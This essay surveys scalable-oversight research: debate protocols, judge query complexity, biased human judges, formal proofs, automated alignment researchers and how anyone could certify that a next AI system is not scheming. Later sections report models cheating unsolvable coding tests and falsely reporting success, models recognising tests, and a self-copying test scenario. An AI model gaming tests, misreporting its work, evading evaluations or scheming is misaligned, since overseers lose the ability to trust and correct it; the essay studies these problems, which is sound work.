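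People also disagree, so a second version lets the box answer yes with some probability. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the studies. She leaves one out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

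This version requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to small changes in individual judgements. If every probability in the box shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must not shift by more than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K².

A 200-step argument that fails if a rater rejects any one step has a K close to 200. If raters who always approved each step start to reject it 0.1% of the time, the whole argument fails about 18% of the time, which is about 180 times the change in the rejection rate. K² is then about 40,000, so checking all 200 steps would take fewer judgements. Even when K is 1, the published protocol takes roughly 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. A "constant number of judgements" can therefore be very large, although proofs of this kind often use generous constants.

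The protocol handles random disagreement among raters because Alice has to predict their average. It doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If 90% of them wrongly believe that a good study needs at least a thousand students, Alice has to predict 90% and will leave out good studies. The theorem guarantees only that the debate reaches the conclusion people would reach if they checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the box answers some questions wrongly.

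Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that Alice can write down an argument of reasonable length for her claim. If "this plan has no flaw" is true but has no such argument, the debate can't establish it.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

The next protocol tries to avoid writing out the full argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is:

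1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Before the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by those he gives its subclaims.

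Suppose Alice makes a bad argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. In the original game, Bob had to challenge one of them and would pick a true one nine times out of ten. Now he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick on that subclaim, his error falls to about one point. She gains very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

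Bob could abuse this role by doubting everything a little, which might defeat a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, however the errors are linked.

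The definition in the first preprint, from 2025, used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The first preprint's main theorem also contained an error, which three of the paper's six authors found before repairing the proof.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The majority can therefore disappear every time even if each supporting study is wrong only a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4.

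### A research argument under the stability condition

Suppose Alice claims that a new training method makes a language model more honest. She might offer five premises, all of which she needs:

- The test questions measure honesty.
- The model can't tell that it is taking a test.
- The comparison model had the same training in every other respect.
- The difference is too large to be chance.
- The effect lasts outside the test.

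Each of the five premises could be wrong one time in five, with no two wrong at once. The conclusion would then fail every time, so ρ is 5. That is the highest ρ an argument with five subclaims can have, so arguments of this form are as unstable as possible.

Alternatively, Alice might present nine experiments that all favour the method and claim that most of them do. Five would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of wrong ones is 9ε, so the probability that five or more are wrong is at most 9ε/5, and ρ is only 1.8.

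The difference grows if Alice defends each subclaim in the same way, and so on for four levels:

| | Five premises, all needed | Nine experiments, majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, ρ | 5 | 1.8 |
| Small claims at the bottom | 625 | 6,561 |
| Rough number of debates before training has a useful signal, ρ⁴ | 625 | 10 |

For the five premises, the debates take about as much work as checking every small claim, but for the nine experiments they take far less. Conceptual arguments usually look more like the five premises, since each step depends on the one before. If Alice can't find a stable way to argue for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. This gives up completeness to keep soundness, as does the rule that accepts only programs without loops.

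If all nine experiments use the same test, and it doesn't measure honesty, then all nine are wrong together. ρ doesn't capture this weakness, and the argument is still stable because the definition allows correlated errors. But if there is a 30% chance that the test is bad, there is a 30% chance that the support for the conclusion is worthless, and ninety more experiments with the same test wouldn't change that. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

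Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be unstable, and use the protocol for subclaims that depend on noisy evidence. This seems sensible, but it doesn't cover conceptual subclaims that are neither formal nor supported by many independent observations.

The soundness guarantee doesn't need stability. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using much more computation than she does, though how much more depends on the number of subclaims per round. One factor in Bob's computation is about 33,000 for five subclaims, 134 million for nine and 10^18 for twenty. The proof also constructs this Bob using the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him.

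Human judgment enters this protocol only in the last round, to decide the small claim that remains. As in doubly-efficient debate, it is modeled as a box that answers yes or no. Random errors in those answers do less harm than systematic ones, because the guarantees concern average earnings over many debates. If people consistently say that a certain test measures honesty when it doesn't, Bob loses points for giving that claim a 10% chance, and training will teach him to say 90%.

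### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. The count includes bits read from both the question and the debate.

The basic method applies cross-examination to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with 1,024 gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then uses 10 bits to name one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads those 10 bits plus Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

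This also works when the circuit only judges a debate. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. A polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, so the number of bits to read grows only in proportion to log n (written O(log n)), where n is the length of the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the computer also gets a hint that has polynomial length and depends only on the length of the question. The method above proves one direction. For the other, a judge who reads at most a × log₂ n bits can reach at most about n^a different places in the debate, counting every value the bits could take. The debaters can leave out the rest, so a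 debate of polynomial length is enough. The judge's rules also fit in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

The same counting argument gives a lower limit. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n bits, because with fewer, some part of the question could never affect the verdict. Tossing coins can save the judge at most about three bits.

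The paper says that "around 20 queries" are enough for a question of a million bits, but 20 is the lower limit, since log₂ of a million is about 20. If the circuit that judges the debate has n² gates, the method takes about 43 bits, and with n³ gates it takes about 63, both still tiny compared with a million.

The number of bits the judge reads doesn't translate directly into hours of a reviewer's time. Reading a bit takes no skill, but a person may need to understand several pages of context to judge one step of a research argument. The model also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the opposing debater can take apart any obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values as open problems.

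A machine that reads bits and applies a gate's rule without error stands in for the human judge. Real judges make mistakes, and when the verdict depends on a single gate, a mistake about that gate makes the verdict wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong about only one gate in a million. If Alice knows which one, she can put her lie there. Bob will point to it, and the judge will wrongly decide that Alice is right.

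### When the judge is biased

Random mistakes are easy to fix by adding judges. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a question, the majority of a 25-judge panel is wrong on less than one question in a million. But if 90% of people make the same mistake, a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more certain.

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 and suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people judge badly. They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify.

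UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the things debate still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for errors in human input. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may then pick any set of questions up to that fraction and change the human answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular small set of human judgements.

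The difficulty is that ε depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet. But trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and nearly all of these could come from that one in a thousand. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect optimisation in automated research to concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

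A commenter argued that Bob could also defeat an honest debater by using his whole allowance on the topic under debate, since questions about any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions. If Alice's claim is about honesty in language models, he could replace every human judgement on that subject, and she would lose even if all those judgements had been correct.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε in Irving's proposal for questions that have no answer key. One reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams who take more time. The other was to raise ε until the AI systems can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. Expert teams would expose careless mistakes, but not a mistaken assumption shared by the whole field. The highest ε at which the systems remain useful may still be lower than people's actual error rate.

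## Claims that have no exact statement

A certificate is useful only if someone has stated exactly what it has to prove. Many questions have no such statement. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reader asked whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP. One commenter answered that most real-world problems are outside NP, starting with the example of buying a refrigerator, where the shopper wants to know which one is best according to their own long-term values.

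To put this question in NP, the shopper would have to write down a logical circuit that can be satisfied exactly when a given fridge is the best one. The commenter has no idea how to write such a circuit, even if it could contain a perfect simulation of the shopper. The circuit would still have to compute the shopper's long-term values, which differ from both what the shopper says and what the shopper buys. A mathematical proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help either, because it would have to start from assumptions about those values, and the shopper couldn't tell whether they were correct.

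The commenter who gave the example of counting a formula's solutions objected to calling the fridge problem "outside NP". Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for choosing the best fridge, whereas anyone can describe one for counting solutions. If the shopper could write a fast function that scored each fridge, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score every fridge in the shop and pick the best.

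The P versus NP analogy seems to fail for claims that have no exact statement. A complexity class is a collection of exactly stated problems, and "which fridge is best for me?" isn't one, so it can't be classified as in NP or not in NP. The difficulty is the same however few fridges there are. For a shop with forty fridges, a table with forty entries would hold all the answers, but nobody knows what the entries should be.

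Some readers thought what mattered was that people still buy fridges. One noted that *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attacks the claim that checking is easy, when the claim in dispute is that checking is easier than producing. For this reader, a product's hidden faults mattered only if making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that checking that a chair is comfortable is easier than building one.

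Wentworth replied that he had often sat at a desk for hours before his neck got sore, and then had to work out that the screen was at a bad angle. He agreed that some properties of a chair, or of a piece of alignment research, are easy to check and therefore easy to delegate, but these usually don't include every property that matters. He argued that alignment work on an AI system can't be delegated if even one property that people need to survive that system is hard to check. Checking can still take less work than producing, but a buyer who saves that work can miss the fault that matters.

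### Three ways to lack an exact test

A research claim can lack an exact test for different reasons:

| What is missing | Example of a claim | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreed test | "This system's idea of death matches ours in new situations" | Argue about what would count as a match |
| A program that can apply the test | "Every step of this written proof follows" | Read the proof and risk a mistake |
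| A test of the claim itself | "This model is honest" | Run a benchmark for lying and argue about what it measures |

The example about death comes from Wentworth, who lists it among properties that may be hard to check. People disagree about whether a patient is dead when the brain has stopped working but machines keep the heart beating. A reviewer comparing the system's answers with "ours" would first have to choose whose answers to use.

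Mathematicians agree on what a proof has to achieve. But most proofs are written in ordinary language with many steps left out, so a person has to judge whether each step follows. More careful reading or a second referee can reduce errors in that judgment, because there is a right answer.

A computer can apply a benchmark thousands of times in exactly the same way, but the result answers a question that someone substituted for the original one.

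Two of the commenter's other examples don't fit this table because their claims are clear enough. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, the product fails, and a worker can't tell whether their own part caused the failure. In the other, a paper claims that a protein called FoxO plays a certain role in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. The worker and the reader lack information, which an investigation or a repeat of the study could provide.

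### Missing facts and matters of taste

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a way to measure the difference between missing information and missing agreement. Let X be the request that a language model receives and Y the right output. The reliability ceiling, R\*, is the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes. No model can do better than this ceiling, however large it is, because it sees only X. The rest of the uncertainty has two parts:

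**1 − R\* = δr + δu**

Here δr is the part that further facts could remove, and δu is the part that depends on taste or opinion and has no fixed answer.

Suppose a shop has four fridges, each equally likely to be the right one, so there are two bits of uncertainty. The shopper mentions that the gap in the kitchen is 60 centimetres wide, which rules out two fridges. One bit remains, so R\* is 1/2. If the choice between the last two depends on the local price of electricity, δr is 1/2 and δu is 0. If it depends on a preference the shopper hasn't formed, δr is 0 and δu is 1/2.

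Majumdar sorts tasks by these two numbers and compares each kind with a complexity class:

| Kind of task | Remaining uncertainty | Examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | None | Arithmetic, formal proofs | P |
| Ideally verifiable | Only δr | Factual questions, medical diagnosis | NP, with the missing facts as the certificate |
| Unverifiable | Some δu | Creative writing, open-ended advice | No efficient checker |

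If two readers with different tastes accept different poems, a checker given only the request and the poem will sometimes be wrong for one of them, because it has to return the same verdict for both. A task such as writing a program that sorts a list also has many acceptable answers, but a checker can accept them all.

Majumdar warns that the comparison is "not a formal equivalence", because an input can determine the right answer without making it feasible to compute. For example, whether a formula is satisfiable depends only on the formula, so nothing is uncertain and satisfiability belongs in the first row, next to P, even though it is NP-complete.

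Another problem with the comparison to NP is that a checker for Satisfiability rejects false certificates, whereas a checker that relies on missing facts has to accept whatever facts it is given. It is therefore sound only if somebody has already checked them. If someone gives it the wrong price of electricity, it will approve the wrong fridge. A computer could also find a formula's solution by searching for long enough, but it can't deduce the price of electricity from other facts, such as the width of the kitchen.

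The two kinds of uncertainty are still worth separating in research. Another experiment may settle whether a training method reduced lying. But if the dispute is about whether leaving out a relevant fact counts as lying, both sides may already agree on every fact. δu is hard to quantify in the second dispute because Majumdar's definitions assume a probability distribution over right answers, and the two sides disagree about what makes an answer right.

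### A person in place of the algorithm

One way to keep the analogy without defining the right answer is to replace the checker V with a human judge H, as Irving and colleagues do. In this human version of NP, a shopper can say yes or no to the fridge on offer without having to define a good fridge.

This works well for a task like the simulated backflip. But when a person accepts an argument, that shows only that they found it persuasive.

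One essay might convince a reader that a training method is safe, and a second might convince the same reader that it isn't. H then accepts an essay as a certificate for each claim, although at least one of the claims is false. A sound checker could never accept certificates for both a claim and its opposite. Reviewers could test their own judgement this way. If skilled advocates can persuade them of either side of a question, they shouldn't treat being persuaded as proof.

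Checking can also take a person too long. A checker that takes n² steps counts as fast in complexity theory, but a reader who needed n² minutes to check an n-page argument would take almost two years, working nonstop, to check a thousand pages.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, has used these human classes to sort the tasks in designing a safe AI system. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out corresponds to P, and checking a whole design for flaws corresponds to NP or coNP. Producing a design without flaws corresponds to Σ₂. Showing that no safe design exists means showing that for every possible design there exists a flaw, which corresponds to a class called Π₂.

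He compared these with the way cryptographers work on ciphers, the methods that people use to encrypt messages:

| Task | How cryptographers handle it |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a cipher | Individual researchers do it |
| Show that a cipher has no flaw | Many people try to break it and fail |
| Design a fast cipher with no flaw | Governments sponsor contests in which the whole field takes part |
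| Show that no cipher above a certain speed is secure | Nobody knows how |

Dai asked a co-author of *AI safety via debate* what kinds of problems would fall outside the human equivalent of NP. The co-author replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument showing why, but admitted that this isn't certain. Dai answered that in cryptography people generally can't find such arguments.

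Cryptographers agree on what it means to break a cipher, but for the fridge, H may not have a fixed value, because the shopper might say yes in the shop, no after a month of listening to the motor, and yes again on seeing the electricity bill. Someone has to decide which of these answers counts before asking whether the question is in human NP. That decision is part of the original problem, and putting a person in the formula doesn't settle it.

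### What a proof assistant certifies

Another approach is to write an exact version of the claim and have a machine check a proof of it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. If the assistant works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used. The assistant cannot check whether that statement matches the claim its author intended. The difference between the two is called the formalisation gap.

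Suppose a client wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and writes this specification:

- For every input list, no number in the output is smaller than the one before it.

A supplier could send a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, together with a perfectly valid proof that it meets the specification. The client can fix this by adding another line:

- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

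These two lines are enough to specify sorting. For a larger task, the client wants to know that the specification omits nothing important. This is a claim of absence, like "this plan has no flaw", but nobody can write the fast procedure Flaw for it, because Flaw would have to compare the specification with what the client wants.

The commenter who proposed the fridge example gives a similar one about software. Formal tools can in principle prove that a large piece of C code from a contractor does what the client wants and has no security holes. But the commenter says that expressing those wishes in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even when the client understands them well enough to try. People can also often reject a wrong answer without being able to say what a right one would be. Another commenter imagines a customer who asks for an app, learns how the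 programmer's version works, and realises that it isn't the right one, but may still not know what to ask for instead.

This problem is much older than AI-written proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work. They expected formal proofs about programs to be too long and tedious to get this treatment. They also pointed out that the requirements for a program start out informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal.

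Proof assistants address the complaint about length, since a computer can check a tedious proof as thoroughly as an elegant one. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) accept formal checking as a way to establish a result even when the people who produced a long proof can't check every step themselves. But they agree with the point about informality, because somebody must still confirm that the formal claim matches the theorem in the paper, which can be difficult. The libraries of definitions that such proofs rely on may also have hidden problems.

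In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, only some of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need almost fourteen years to read them. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader who only wants to know whether the result is true can skip the argument and study the formal statement and its definitions. For manuscripts without one, somebody also has to check the reasoning.

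### A correct calculation for the wrong claim

Computers also check parts of proofs otherwise written in ordinary language. Tian and Narayanan describe a common pattern in which an author argues that a theorem follows from a finite number of calculations, and a computer then carries them out. They insist on reporting the two steps separately, because a certificate for the calculations doesn't show that the theorem follows from them.

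A small example is the claim that x⁴ − 4x + 4 is positive for every real number x. A computer can't try every number, but a short argument deals with most of them:

1. If x is 0 or less, neither x⁴ nor −4x is negative, so the total is at least 4.
2. If x is 2 or more, x⁴ is at least 8x, so the total is at least 4x + 4.
3. Only the numbers between 0 and 2 remain, and the computer cuts this range into ten pieces of width 0.2.
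4. On the piece from a to b, the total is never below a⁴ − 4b + 4, which the computer works out exactly.

The lowest of the ten results is 0.2, for the piece from 1 to 1.2, so the claim is true. Suppose the author had mistakenly asked the computer, in the second step, to check only the numbers from 0 to 1. All five calculations would be correct, and anyone who repeated them would get the same results, but the author would not have proved the claim for the numbers between 1 and 2.

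Tian and Narayanan therefore grade the two parts on separate scales. The scale for reasoning runs from no complete check, through checks by the authors and by an independent expert, to formal verification. The scale for calculations runs from no calculations that matter to the proof, through ordinary numerical evidence and rigorous certificates, to certificates that someone has reproduced independently or verified formally. The weakest part that the theorem needs determines how far anyone should trust the whole.

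Most AI safety research has the same structure, but its first step is much weaker. A team might reduce "this model is safe to deploy" to "this model scores above 95% on these six tests". A computer can confirm the scores, but the step from the scores to safety is a prose argument that usually depends on words with no exact definition.

### Turning fuzzy work into a score

Leike has tried to work around this by finding parts of alignment research that people can measure. In the terms used by Bowkis and colleagues, this makes some fuzzy tasks crisp. In *Alignment is not solved*, he also guesses at why his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. The fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers may not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. Researchers need correct answers to measure progress, so if he is right, they may be measuring it on tasks unlike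 the ones that matter.

Leike gives several examples of work that already has a score. In automated auditing, one AI system tries to make another misbehave in an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third grades the transcript. He calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment available. For methods of supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, he points to performance gap recovered, or PGR. A strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one, and the score measures how much of the distance between them it covers:

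**PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)**

"Weak" is the weaker model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weaker model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If these are 60%, 81% and 90%, the PGR is (81 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 21/30, or 70%.

Researchers need the correct answers to compute the ceiling, and even to measure the student. Nobody has those answers for the questions the method is meant for, which people can't answer reliably. Researchers therefore test it on questions with known answers and keep those answers out of the training. A method could recover 70% of the gap on these questions because the strong model had already learned from human writing what people consider a right answer to questions of that kind. It might then do much worse on questions that no human has answered. A high PGR is some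 evidence for a method, but the claim that it will also work on questions without known answers again rests on an argument in prose.

For areas without a score, Leike suggests writing a list of grading criteria, letting AI researchers optimise against it, and rewriting it whenever they find a way to cheat. If the AI researchers lack the taste to choose good projects, people could let them try many, ask them to repeat the experiments, and then keep the interesting results. Leike says decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his researchers' time. Such decisions can still matter a lot, since a five-minute choice of what to measure can determine the value of months of experiments. A reader of his post objects that researchers make these choices throughout the work, even when deciding what to plot, so nobody can check them separately and their errors may build up.

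### The automated researchers' scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents repair faults in small language models. The experiment shows how much a team can achieve once it has a score. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 had closed 75% of the gap.

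Each agent tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these fractions, which makes it hard to succeed while neglecting one benchmark. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if one fraction is 0, so is the geometric mean. The team also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it tested the methods on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

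The results were good on all of these measures:

- For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.
- The improvement also held for models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.
- In audits of up to five turns of conversation, the treated models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every test.
- On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

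The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the team applied the test of general abilities. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A score used as a substitute can therefore rise without much change in the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Several different benchmarks gave better protection against this. The hidden benchmark and the audits give good reason to believe that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did more than learn to pass particular tests.

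The benchmark results are weaker evidence that the agents made the models honest. Chen and colleagues write that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, whereas other alignment tasks depend on fallible human judgement. But people had to choose the benchmarks, and the division of labour the paper proposes leaves that choice to humans. The experiment counts a model as deceptive if, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false. A model that says only true things but leaves out relevant facts would pass.

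It may be reasonable to call that model honest. The agents could run for another year without providing any evidence on this question, because every method they tried would be scored by the same definition of honesty. Someone who thinks the definition is too narrow has to argue for a wider one, since there is no benchmark for comparing definitions.

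## What could serve as a certificate for a conceptual claim

Someone who wants a wider definition of honesty has to argue for it, and a reviewer has to judge the argument. The reviewer's job would be easy if some kind of evidence did for such arguments what a divisor does for "91 is composite". It would have to meet four demands:

- It is short.
- A fixed procedure can check it.
- Every true claim has it (completeness).
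- No false claim has it (soundness).

People already support conceptual claims with counterexamples, successful predictions, step-by-step arguments and records of surviving criticism. None of these meets all four demands:

| Evidence | Short | Fixed procedure | Exists for every true claim | Absent for every false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Yes | No, people have to accept the case | No, it only refutes general claims | No |
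| Successful prediction | Usually | For the measurement, but not for what it means | No | No |
| Argument in accepted steps | Only if the argument is | For the bookkeeping, but not for the steps | No | No |
| Survival of criticism | No, the search has no natural end | No | Only if no bad objection succeeds | No |

Formal proofs and debate transcripts don't work as certificates for conceptual claims. A formal proof still needs an informal argument that what it proves is the intended claim, and a debate transcript depends on the judgment of whoever evaluates it.

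### "The next system is not scheming"

The claim that the next AI system is not scheming is a hard case for all four. Bowkis and colleagues call a system scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A system that cheats on a coding test just to get a better score is not scheming in this sense.

They describe a research programme that has to settle this claim repeatedly. It starts with a system, Agent 0, that is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to gather evidence about its successor, Agent 1. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to study Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates this probability:

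**P(Agent N + 1 is not scheming | evidence)**

The estimate has to be calibrated. If assessors give many systems a 99% chance of not scheming, about 99 in 100 of those systems should turn out not to be scheming. Assessors can't tell from one system whether their estimate was calibrated, because a 99% estimate allows for the occasional schemer. If Agent N + 1 will also do research, the assessors must estimate whether people can judge that research well enough for the next round.

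### A job, ten coins and a stolen Buick

A counterexample comes closest to a certificate when the aim is to refute a general claim. Many philosophers had defined knowledge as a true belief that somebody has good reasons to hold. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), only about three pages long, challenges this definition with the best-known counterexample in philosophy.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones apply for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but most philosophers agree that he didn't know it.

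There is no procedure for checking that last judgement. Readers rely on intuition, and their intuitions may differ. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) tested this in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* by telling students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About 74% of the Western students said that Bob only believes Jill drives an American car. More than half of the students of East Asian descent, and about 61% of those of South Asian descent, said that he really knows it.

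If that difference had held up, Gettier's case would have refuted the definition for some readers and not for others. But the two Asian groups had only about two dozen students each, and several later studies failed to find the difference. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery et al., 2017) tested people at 24 sites in 17 languages and found Gettier's intuition to be widespread. This is decent evidence that people share a concept of knowledge. Getting that evidence took a large international survey, and nobody has run one on whether people consider an AI system honest when it leaves out relevant facts.

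Even a counterexample that everybody accepts can show only that a definition is wrong. Philosophers have proposed many repaired definitions of knowledge since 1963, and no counterexample could show that any of them is right.

A counterexample to the scheming claim would be an episode in which the system schemes. A record of the system planning to sabotage its successor and hiding the plan would be fairly clear, but most misbehaviour is harder to classify. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures that, on coding tasks that can't be completed, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples.

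Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current systems to something like subconscious drives combined with motivated reasoning, rather than intentional sabotage. It mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and still considers the problem serious. Another reader could interpret the same behaviour, such as a false report of success, as evidence of a hidden objective. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as "strategic" before either could use such a report as a counterexample.

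### When a prediction fails

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper pointed out that general theories are easier to refute than to verify. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. A coNP claim such as "this plan has no flaw" has the same asymmetry. A successful prediction doesn't certify a theory, because false theories also make true predictions.

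The physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), that refutation isn't simple either, because scientists never test a theory alone. They need auxiliary assumptions, for example about their instruments, to get a prediction from it. If a theory T and an assumption A together imply a result and the result doesn't occur, logic shows only that at least one of them is false.

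Astronomers have been both right and wrong to blame a failed prediction on the assumption that they knew all the planets. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Some astronomers suspected an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

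A test for scheming has the same problem. Suppose researchers give a system a chance to copy itself to another computer and predict that it won't.

| Result | What people may conclude | What somebody can reply |
|---|---|---|
| It copies itself | It is scheming | It was playing the part that the artificial scenario suggested |
| It doesn't copy itself | It isn't scheming | It recognised the test |

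If a scheming system would recognise the test and pass it as reliably as a harmless one, a pass is no evidence that a system is harmless. Researchers can try to check separately whether this is the case. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Leike's colleagues at Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. They removed the data, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. They also examined the model's internal workings to estimate how much this awareness had improved its test results, and their best guess is that the effect was fairly small.

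This makes the good test results more convincing. But the methods for looking inside a model also rest on assumptions, so Duhem's problem now applies to those assumptions, for which the researchers may have better evidence.

Replication also helps guard against chance results. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Leike's suggestion that AI researchers replicate their most interesting results many times would catch flukes like these, but not a scenario that the system always recognises, because every replication would give the same misleading result.

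Some claims also make no prediction that anyone can test in time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" if people can't evaluate it by experiment or formal methods before they need the verdict. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the concepts of space and time, but it doesn't count as conceptual research by this definition, because physicists could test its predictions.

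A claim can stop being conceptual when somebody finds a way to test it. Carlsmith says this has already happened to some ideas about deceptive AI, which researchers could only discuss until systems became capable enough for experiments. The claim that Agent N + 1 will not scheme after deployment makes a prediction, but the decisive test is to deploy the agent and observe what it does.

### Fifty steps at 98%

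If nobody can test the whole claim, a reviewer might split the argument for it into steps and judge each one. Developers of dangerous technology do something similar in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI system, one step might be that a test measures honesty, and another that the results still hold after deployment.

Suppose an argument depends on all 50 of its steps, and each step the judge accepts has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To have 95% confidence in the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step.

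Extra judges help only if their mistakes are independent. If three such judges vote on each step and each is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that all 50 majority verdicts are right rises to about 94%.

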